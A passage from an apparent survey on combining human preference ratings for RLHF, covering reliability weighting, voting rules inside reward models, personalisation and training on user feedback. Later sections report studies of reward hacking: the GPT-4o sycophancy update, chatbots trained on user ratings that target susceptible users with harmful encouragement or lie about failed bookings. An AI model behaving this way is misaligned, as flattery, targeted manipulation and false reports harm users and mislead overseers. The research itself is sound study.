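The log-odds weights are 2.94 for each majority rater and 0.75 for each minority rater. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 6% (20 × 0.75 / (20 × 0.75 + 80 × 2.94)).

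Now suppose the minority makes up 40% of the target population. Post-stratification doubles its members' weights and multiplies everyone else's by 0.75. If the developer multiplies the reliability weights by these factors, the minority's share recovers only to about 15%.

| Weights used | Minority's share of total weight | Weighted share choosing the minority's response on contested items | Score advantage of the majority's response |
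|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 23% | 1.21 |
| Reliability only | 6% | 10% | 2.15 |
| Reliability and post-stratification | 15% | 18% | 1.51 |
| Post-stratification only | 40% | 41% | 0.36 |

Reliability weighting makes the score gap six times as large as it should be. Checking only which response wins would miss this, because the majority's response wins in every row. With a training strength of β = 5, the model would almost always give the majority's response on contested items, compared with 86% of the time using post-stratification alone.

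The developer could instead rescale the reliability weights so that the minority's total is 40%, but the weights within the group would still favour raters who agree with the majority. Suppose half the minority raters disagree with the majority on 50% of items and the other half on 10%. Their apparent accuracies are 50% and 86%, so the first half get zero weight and the second half get the group's entire 40%.

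In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated a similar conflict among 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. There were 500 items, and each received five labels. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often individuals answered at random. Dawid-Skene and four other methods recovered the majority's views well, but got worse at recovering the minority's as the groups disagreed on more items. With five labels from an 80–20 pool, minority raters would outnumber the others on only about 6% of items, so these methods usually start from the majority's answer.

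NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each group of raters and counts a rater as unreliable only when they disagree with their own group's label. It recovered most of the minority's views with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes a single true label.

The method needs enough raters from each group. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for the minority's views. At 10%, even 15 labels per item did not match that accuracy.

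Results with real people were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings, then tested how well the classifiers predicted the answers of held-out raters in each demographic group. NUTMEG's labels improved predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. This may be because the method assumes that everyone in a group views an item the same way. When people within a group disagree, as POPQUORN's raters often do, NUTMEG can treat a sincere dissenter as careless.

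### Measuring reliability without penalising disagreement

Reliability weights are safest when the questions have checkable answers and raters make their errors independently. A rater's values don't affect whether code runs or whether a reply states a drug dose correctly. Huang and colleagues say their "true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but the calculation still gives less weight to raters who disagree with that summary, whatever their reason.

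Shared errors can distort the calculation even when there is a correct answer. Suppose three of five raters copy from the same AI tool, which is right 60% of the time, while the other two work independently and are right 90% of the time. The three always form a majority, so when accuracy is measured against the majority vote, they appear 100% accurate and the better raters only 58%. Dawid-Skene would start from these figures and would not correct them.

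Gold questions avoid both problems by testing raters on items whose answers the developer has already verified. In the worked example, both groups would score 95% on gold questions drawn from the uncontested 70% of items. Every rater would therefore get the same reliability weight, and post-stratification would then restore the minority's full 40%. But if the developer's staff wrote "correct" answers for contested items, the gold questions would measure agreement with the staff, as InstructGPT's screening test did.

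A short test also gives imprecise weights. With 50 gold questions, a rater whose true accuracy is 95% could easily score 92% or 98%, which would give weights of 2.44 or 3.89. The developer should shrink the estimates or cap the weights so that one lucky answer doesn't give a rater much more influence.

For questions without a correct answer, the developer can repeat some items and compare raters with themselves. If someone reports their view correctly with probability p, and any mistakes are independent, they give the same answer twice with probability

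a = p² + (1 − p)²

For raters who do better than chance, this gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. In the worked example, where the two groups conflict, every rater would repeat their answer 90.5% of the time, including on contested items, and the formula would correctly give 95% for both groups. The formula doesn't use anyone else's answers, so holding an unpopular view doesn't lower a rater's estimate.

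Repeated items have the same weaknesses here as in screening. The developer should also compare raters on the same items, because those who mostly judged close pairs would otherwise look less reliable.

Raters' consistency can also be related to their opinions. In PluriHarms, for example, giving more weight to the more consistent raters would make the labels stricter. Before training, the developer should compare the weighted and unweighted results on contested items. If the weights move many of those results in the same direction, the developer should find out why before using the weights.

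## Combining raters who disagree

Careful raters who make no mistakes can still choose differently between the same two responses because they want different things. Weighting raters by reliability can't resolve this kind of disagreement. A developer needs a rule for combining conflicting choices into one model, or has to train more than one. Pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting a single reward model is one such rule, although developers rarely describe it that way.

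### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters always choose the response they rank higher, and each pair appears equally often in the data.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
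| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Response A beats both of the others, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. If a model initially gives the three responses equally often, training with β = 5 makes it answer B 82% of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds generally. With evenly sampled pairs, unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score, the scores rank responses by Borda count. In this voting method, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

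This is because one score per response can match the raters' split on a single pair, but usually not on several pairs at once. The best fit then matches only each response's average win rate. The fitted model above gives A the correct average of 60%, but puts A's chance of beating B at 42%. Because a higher score always means a higher fitted average, the response with the highest average win rate gets the top score.

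B is a defensible winner because it is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. The usual criticism of Borda count is that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

The result also depends on which pairs raters see. If the developer collects only A–B and A–C comparisons, A scores 0.41 higher than both B and C. B and C get the same score, even though every rater prefers B to C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that this happens because the fit minimises the mismatch between predicted and actual choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

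Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, so they can't give every response whatever score fits best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that, when rewards are a weighted sum of a response's features, the standard fit can rank one response above another even though every rater prefers the second.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first. Paid raters probably have little reason to lie, but people voting on a political question might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove that incentive, particularly random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's ranking. In the example, it would choose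 A 60% of the time and B 40%.

### Near-duplicate responses

C is no rater's favourite, but the winner depends on whether raters see it. Near-copies of a response can also change the result. The table assumes that raters split evenly between copies.

| Candidate set | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 70% | B |
| A and B | 60% | 40% | A |
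| A, B, C and three near-copies of A | 54% | 52% | A |
| A, B, C and three near-copies of B | 60% | 58% | A |

Copies of B hurt B because B beats them only half the time and they make up most of its opponents. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, so a developer could create this problem without meaning to.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding a near-copy of a response can substantially change the scores from the standard fit. To correct this, they give more weight to unusual responses. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together, and weight each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then split roughly the weight that one response would have had. If the four versions of A in the table shared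 one response's weight, B would come first again.

They tested both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model played three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but adding near-copies put art on top. The weighted method's scores barely changed. The researchers built the dataset to show the problem, so the test doesn't measure how often it happens in practice. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas real datasets often include only one comparison per response.

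### Majority labels and pooled ratings

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. With enough raters per pair, this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

A small panel's majority vote often differs from the majority preference of the population it was drawn from. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a panel of three randomly chosen raters will pick A only about 65% of the time, and a panel of 21 will pick it about 83% of the time. Majority voting in a large panel also hides how much the raters disagree, because a 51–49 split produces the same label as a 99–1 split.

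Keeping every rating preserves the size of the majority and requires only one rater per pair. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity more this way than with majority voting, though this also gave them more labels to train on. The result is close to Borda count, so it depends on which pairs are compared, and the single score still doesn't show how divided the raters were.

A developer can choose a different rule by changing the training loss. *Differential Voting* (2026) provides losses for Copeland's rule and for Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' pairwise choices. Both rules put A first in the example.

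### Strength of preference

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 point each because the information slightly annoys them, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grant gains 1.2 points per user on average, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons.

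If the low-income students gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would leave users 0.4 points worse off on average, but the comparisons would look the same, so no method can distinguish these cases using only the comparisons. Asking people to rate how useful the information is would help, provided they use the scale in similar ways.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction this can cost. They define distortion as the highest average satisfaction that any permitted model could provide, divided by the average that the trained model provides, in the worst case. Each user's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and users choose according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

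P(user prefers A to B) = σ(k × (satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B))

With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5, this is 2.53, so users could get as little as 39% of the possible satisfaction, no matter how many of them the developer asked. For RLHF, the guarantee is 6.4 if nothing limits how far training can move the model.

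When training has to keep the model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. For example, most comparisons might involve a popular response C, while a small minority loves B and everyone else slightly prefers A to B. B can then beat C more often than A does, and because A and B are rarely compared directly, the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C, the choice is mostly between A and B, and training favours B even though most people prefer A. DPO has the same problem.

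Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by working directly with the win rates. It searches for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix the training limit allows. Gölz and colleagues proved that this achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.53, however the developer samples pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case. In the 60–40 example, Nash learning would always answer A, because A beats both other answers. If people get 2 points from their first choice, 1 from their second and none from their last, A gives an average of 1.2 points and B gives 1.4. The 40% would also get their last choice every time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as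 a whole but not the groups within it. Learning a separate solution for every combination of overlapping groups could require 2^K solutions for K groups, or 1,024 for ten.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread s for each response, and

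P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This needs only ordinary comparisons, without rater IDs. A polarising response should get a wide spread and a broadly acceptable one a narrow spread. The developer can then inspect the responses with wide spreads, or train the model to avoid them.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on the two sets mixed together, without labels showing which criterion applied. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful replies from a model. The distributional results below come from a version that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores.

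| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Chose the more helpful reply to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary reward model | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary reward model | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

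Judging a response by the low end of the distributional model's range of scores cut jailbreak failures by almost half compared with an ordinary reward model, but lowered helpfulness by 2 points. The improvement came from this cautious scoring, since the distributional model's average scores did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model's.

Developers can also use the method to detect hidden disagreement. In the version with an average and a spread, the text of the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed.

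The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores. If the raters held opposing values, the same caution would steer a model away from anything a minority strongly dislikes, including responses that matter a great deal to other people. The spread also doesn't show which raters disagree. The formula treats a rater's opinions of the two responses as independent, which is often wrong, so the spreads may be inaccurate.

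### Can one reward model serve opposed groups?

If group 1 prefers A to B and group 2 prefers B to A, a single score can't rank both groups' favourites first. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) derives a minimum for how much a group loses by sharing a model instead of having one trained for it alone. This minimum rises as the group's share of the raters falls and as its preferences differ more from those of other groups. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

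They also measured the effect using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. The table shows how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage had happened by the time the majority outnumbered the minority two to one. At ten to one, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing.

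The impossibility argument assumes that the groups want different things, rather than just reading the instructions differently, and that the prompt gives no clue about who is asking. If a user mentions that they are religious, for example, the same reward model can favour a different reply for them.

The argument also assumes that no other response would satisfy both groups. In another experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but too long, even though a review can be both positive and short. This happened because the single reward gave too little weight to the minority's preference, which a better training objective could fix.

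When preferences really are incompatible, no shared model can satisfy everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that gives the majority's answer every time always disappoints the other 49%, while one that gives each answer as often as users prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time.

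### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF trains a model to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently doing worst. If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method finds them from the raters' choices:

1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its assigned raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
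5. Train the language model, at each step raising the reward of the group with the lowest score.

Steps 2 and 3 need rater IDs and enough comparisons from each person to tell the groups apart.

In the 60–40 example, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and last choices, the best policy for the worst-off group is to answer A a third of the time and B the rest. Both groups then average 1.33 points. Always answering B would raise the overall average to 1.4 but give group 1 only 1 point. Maximising the worst-off group's score ignores group sizes, so the best policy would be the same if group 2 made up 1% of the raters. This protects small minorities but also gives a tiny group with extreme preferences as much influence as everyone else combined.

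The method also has to compare how satisfied different groups are, which preference data can't show. Adding a constant to all of a group's Bradley-Terry scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but can change which group looks worst off. If group 2's scores were all one point higher, the policy would switch to answering A two thirds of the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 judged whether each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original's. For the groups in the minority in the unbalanced pools, answers from models trained with MaxMin were preferred 56–60% of the time, compared with 45–46% for models trained with a single reward model based on a ten-to-one pool.

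However, the MaxMin models appear to have learned from evenly split pools. A single reward model trained on an evenly split pool had win rates of 52–54% for the same groups, so much of the improvement may have come from balancing the data. The remaining gaps of 2 to 8 points are uncertain because there were only 50 test prompts.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to DPO. The method requires a group label for each rater. It raises the weight of groups with a high training loss, so the model learns more from the people whose choices it predicts worst. The loss depends only on differences between scores, which avoids the problem with added constants. In tests on survey data from different countries, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups.

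A high loss can also come from inconsistent raters. If a group chooses at random, its loss can't fall below 0.69, so the group could keep gaining weight even though the model can't learn anything from its choices. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group may lower average performance, and offer a version of their method that balances the two aims. Their model also receives the group's name or number with each prompt, so it can answer groups differently, but the developer must know each user's group.

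### A reward model for each person

Training a separate reward model for every user would take far too much data. Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead learn a set of features that all users share, and a set of weights for each person:

r(person, response) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The features come from many raters' comparisons, labelled with anonymous IDs. To adapt the model to a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that user's weights, which takes a few comparisons and a simple statistical fit.

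The researchers also derived a bound on how far performance on new people can fall short of performance on the training data. If the number of raters is fixed, the bound does not shrink to zero however many comparisons each rater makes. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different rater. This agrees with the design-effect calculation for ordinary pools. However, a single comparison gives little information about that rater's own weights.

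They tested the method on 500 new simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After 10 comparisons from a user, the model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. Adjusting the last layer of an ordinary reward model didn't help either, so the shared features have to come from data that distinguishes between raters. The simulated users followed the kind of formula the method assumes, which made their choices easier to predict than real people's. When eight or ten existing reward models replaced the simulated users, the method matched or beat the ordinary approach in most cases.

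*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. The benefit of personalisation depended on how much the users disagreed.

| Dataset | Users | Each user's agreement with the majority | Effect of personalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated, with opposed preferences | 51–59% | Largest gain in accuracy |
| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models | 33–93% | Clear gain |
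| TL;DR | Five people judging summaries | 81–87% | Little gain |

When users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, and the best method, which also learned from other users' choices, improved on this by up to 6%. However, for the user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, the separate model captured their preferences, while the method that also learned from others captured them only partly and an ordinary reward model did not capture them.

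For a new user, the best method needed 30 to 300 comparisons to approach the accuracy of a separate model trained on about 100,000. Few people would make even 30 comparisons before using an assistant, so a developer would probably have to collect them gradually.

Personalisation can also make a reward model worse at judging qualities that shouldn't vary between users, such as safety and accuracy. When Dong and colleagues adapted an existing reward model to individuals in P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%, though they changed little with TL;DR. Keeping safety and accuracy outside the personal weights might limit this damage. Barreto and colleagues say that fixed features for these qualities would be easy to add to their design, but they did not test whether this prevents the loss.

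The strongest results in both papers come from simulated users, whose preferences never change. Personalisation brought little benefit on the only dataset in which individual people made the choices, but that dataset covered five people and one narrow task. It is therefore still unclear how much personalisation would improve an ordinary assistant.

### Choosing a rule

Which rule makes sense depends on the raters' role. The table uses Coyne's roles and adds a case in which people judge only for themselves.

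| Rule | Role it suits | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Extending the designers' judgement | The designers review close votes |
| Vote weighted by reliability | Evidence about a fact | The developer can measure accuracy without using the majority as the answer key |
| One reward model fitted to every rating | Evidence about which response a community would broadly accept | The pairs are evenly sampled and near-copies don't dominate |
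| Predicted distribution of ratings | Evidence about how far a community disagrees | The developer decides separately what to do about the disagreement |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Authority | The panel has agreed to this aim and to how it will compare groups |
| A reward model for each person | People judging for themselves | The question is one of personal taste, and safety and accuracy stay fixed |

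## Using feedback from a product's own users

Some companies also train on users' reactions, such as thumbs-ups, hearts, choices between two replies, or whether the user keeps chatting. Votes on Arena are similar because visitors write their own prompts.

Unlike paid raters, users choose whether to use the product, what to ask and whether to give feedback. They also judge their own conversations, and many can't check the response they get because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to.

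Very few users react to replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot received a heart. If people who like a reply are more likely to react, the ratings will be too positive. Suppose 40% of users like a reply and 60% dislike it, but 3% of those who like it leave a rating, compared with 1% of those who dislike it. Two thirds of the ratings will then be positive. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't fix composition bias in a paid pool. Weighting users by age or country wouldn't fix it either, unless age or country explained who chose to react.

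A thumbs-up rates a single response, with no rejected response to compare it to. Generous raters therefore give more thumbs-ups, whereas in a preference comparison their generosity applies to both responses and cancels out.

### What users know

The best argument for asking users is that they know what they wanted. Only the person who asked can say whether a holiday plan suited their family or whether a suggested fix got their printer working. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match everyday users' priorities. Users' reactions are also free, and even rare ones can be numerous enough to train on. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict heart reactions using a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart.

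That model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in how often users gave hearts. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, but this may be because people who already liked the product did both.

Users also supply realistic prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained one copy on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live test, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the copy trained on newer prompts. This is a good reason to train on users' prompts, even when other people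 rate the responses.

### When people react

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several kinds of user behaviour, including giving a thumbs-up and continuing the conversation within ten minutes, and found four biases.

| What users did | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Ignored clarifying questions and rated the final answer | To give a long answer instead of asking what the user means |
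| Gave a thumbs-up while saying goodbye | To flatter people and wish them good night |
| Gave a different mix of positive and negative ratings for each task, such as romantic role-play or image generation | To recognise the task instead of judging the reply |
| Reacted to how the conversation had gone so far | To score the earlier messages instead of the latest reply |

They decided these predictions were too easy to exploit to use directly in reinforcement learning, and kept paid raters' preferences as the main reward. The predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation only helped to rank samples. The team generated several replies to a user's message, kept the best one if it scored highly enough, and trained the chat model to imitate it. This limits the damage from a biased score because the score is only used to choose among a few existing replies, whereas reinforcement learning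 keeps searching for new replies that score higher.

Over-optimisation was a risk with paid ratings as well as with users' thumbs-ups. Two reward models, both apparently trained on paid raters' judgements, gave different results for the twelfth version of the chat model. The one trained on users' conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, and the one trained on internal conversations only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning of over-optimisation.

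Most of the other versions did raise engagement, but engagement isn't the same as benefit to the user. The team had asked paid raters which reply was more engaging, so hiring them gave Meta cleaner data without changing what it was trying to maximise.

### How much weight to give a heart

Han and colleagues used hearts directly as a reward in a live test. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, keeping the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

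| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

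Safety scores also fell. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes marked down good refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Only the weight changed, so this is unusually direct evidence of how user feedback affects a trained model. The 10% increase in hearts at the lower weight is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated every prompt as independent although one person can send many. A design effect of just 1.2 would make that increase statistically insignificant, while the 28% increase would remain significant with a design effect of about 9.

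### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT's training already combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

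OpenAI did not give the weights in its account, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering reply, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points above the correction. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward and 20% on the thumbs reward, the correction leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If only the weights change, to 60% and 40%, the correction trails by 0.2. If the model starts out giving both replies equally often and β is 5, it ends up giving the correction 88% of the time with the first weighting and 27% with the second.

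Thumbs ratings were one of several suspected causes. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

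OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release. In an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

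The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on such a test. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal a fault in the new reward, which came from the same kind of data.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to consider an optional trial phase for interested users, and to block releases over problems with honesty or personality even when A/B results look good.

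### From agreeable ratings to a sycophantic model

Shapira and colleagues worked out when biased ratings make a model more sycophantic:

1. Raters compare a reply that accepts a user's false belief with one that corrects it. Only these mixed pairs can raise the scores of agreeing replies relative to corrections.
2. If Bradley-Terry holds, the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing reply in these pairs equals the average score advantage of agreeing.
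3. As in the two-group example, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(βr), so agreement becomes more common if the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections.

The share of agreeing replies after training is

p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where p is the share before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for agreeing replies and corrections. Suppose raters prefer agreement in 55% of every kind of mixed pair, a score advantage of 0.20. With β = 5, a model that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time would do so 54% of the time after training. One that started at 1% would reach only 2.7%. A mild bias in the ratings therefore matters most on questions where the model is already unsure of itself.

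A few excellent corrections can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters prefer agreement to nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is very clear, to agreement 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), and strong training would favour the clear correction. This is another reason to include good corrections in the candidate set, though a few flattering replies that score extremely highly can have the opposite effect.

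Raters may prefer replies that agree with a mistaken user because agreement seems kinder or because they share the mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because the rater is then the mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. A developer could test it by having the person who wrote a prompt and an independent rater judge the same two replies. Paying people wouldn't remove this bias if, as in PRISM, they rate replies to their own prompts.

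Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from agreeing replies:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the 55% example, the penalty of 0.20 exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. The researchers cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but they did not train a model with their own version. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and a model under strong training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

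### A few susceptible users

User feedback can also teach a model to treat people differently, because the conversation contains clues about the user who will rate it. A model normally has no such clues about a paid rater.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from another language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Users whose profiles suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. The other users had more independent personalities and did not reward encouragement.

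When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could get good ratings from both groups by answering them differently, whereas a 2% minority would have little influence on a model that had to answer everyone in the same way. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

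The researchers had limited success fixing the problem. Adding existing safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in a booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began persuading users not to book instead.

The simulation can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward it. The chatbot could still identify those users when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible, which makes the targeting result more convincing. But the models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

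Later work found smaller effects with simulated audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win sales, votes and social media engagement from 20 simulated people. They used GPT-4o to check the models' messages for problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation. These problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same training method. Real people preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original's 56% of the time, so at least some of what appealed to the simulated audience also appealed to them.

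In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier on over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The classifier flagged conversations that might distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common severe problem appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

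Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often with regret, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. A rating can't reflect errors the user hasn't noticed or regret that comes later. The study doesn't show how the same users would have rated a better reply, so it can't prove that they preferred the harmful one.

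Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to bring out these problems neither increased nor reduced the problems much. A more carefully built reward model may therefore avoid the bias in raw thumbs ratings, but it won't necessarily correct these problems.

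### Users who choose different products

Self-selection starts when people choose which product to use, before they rate any replies. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude.

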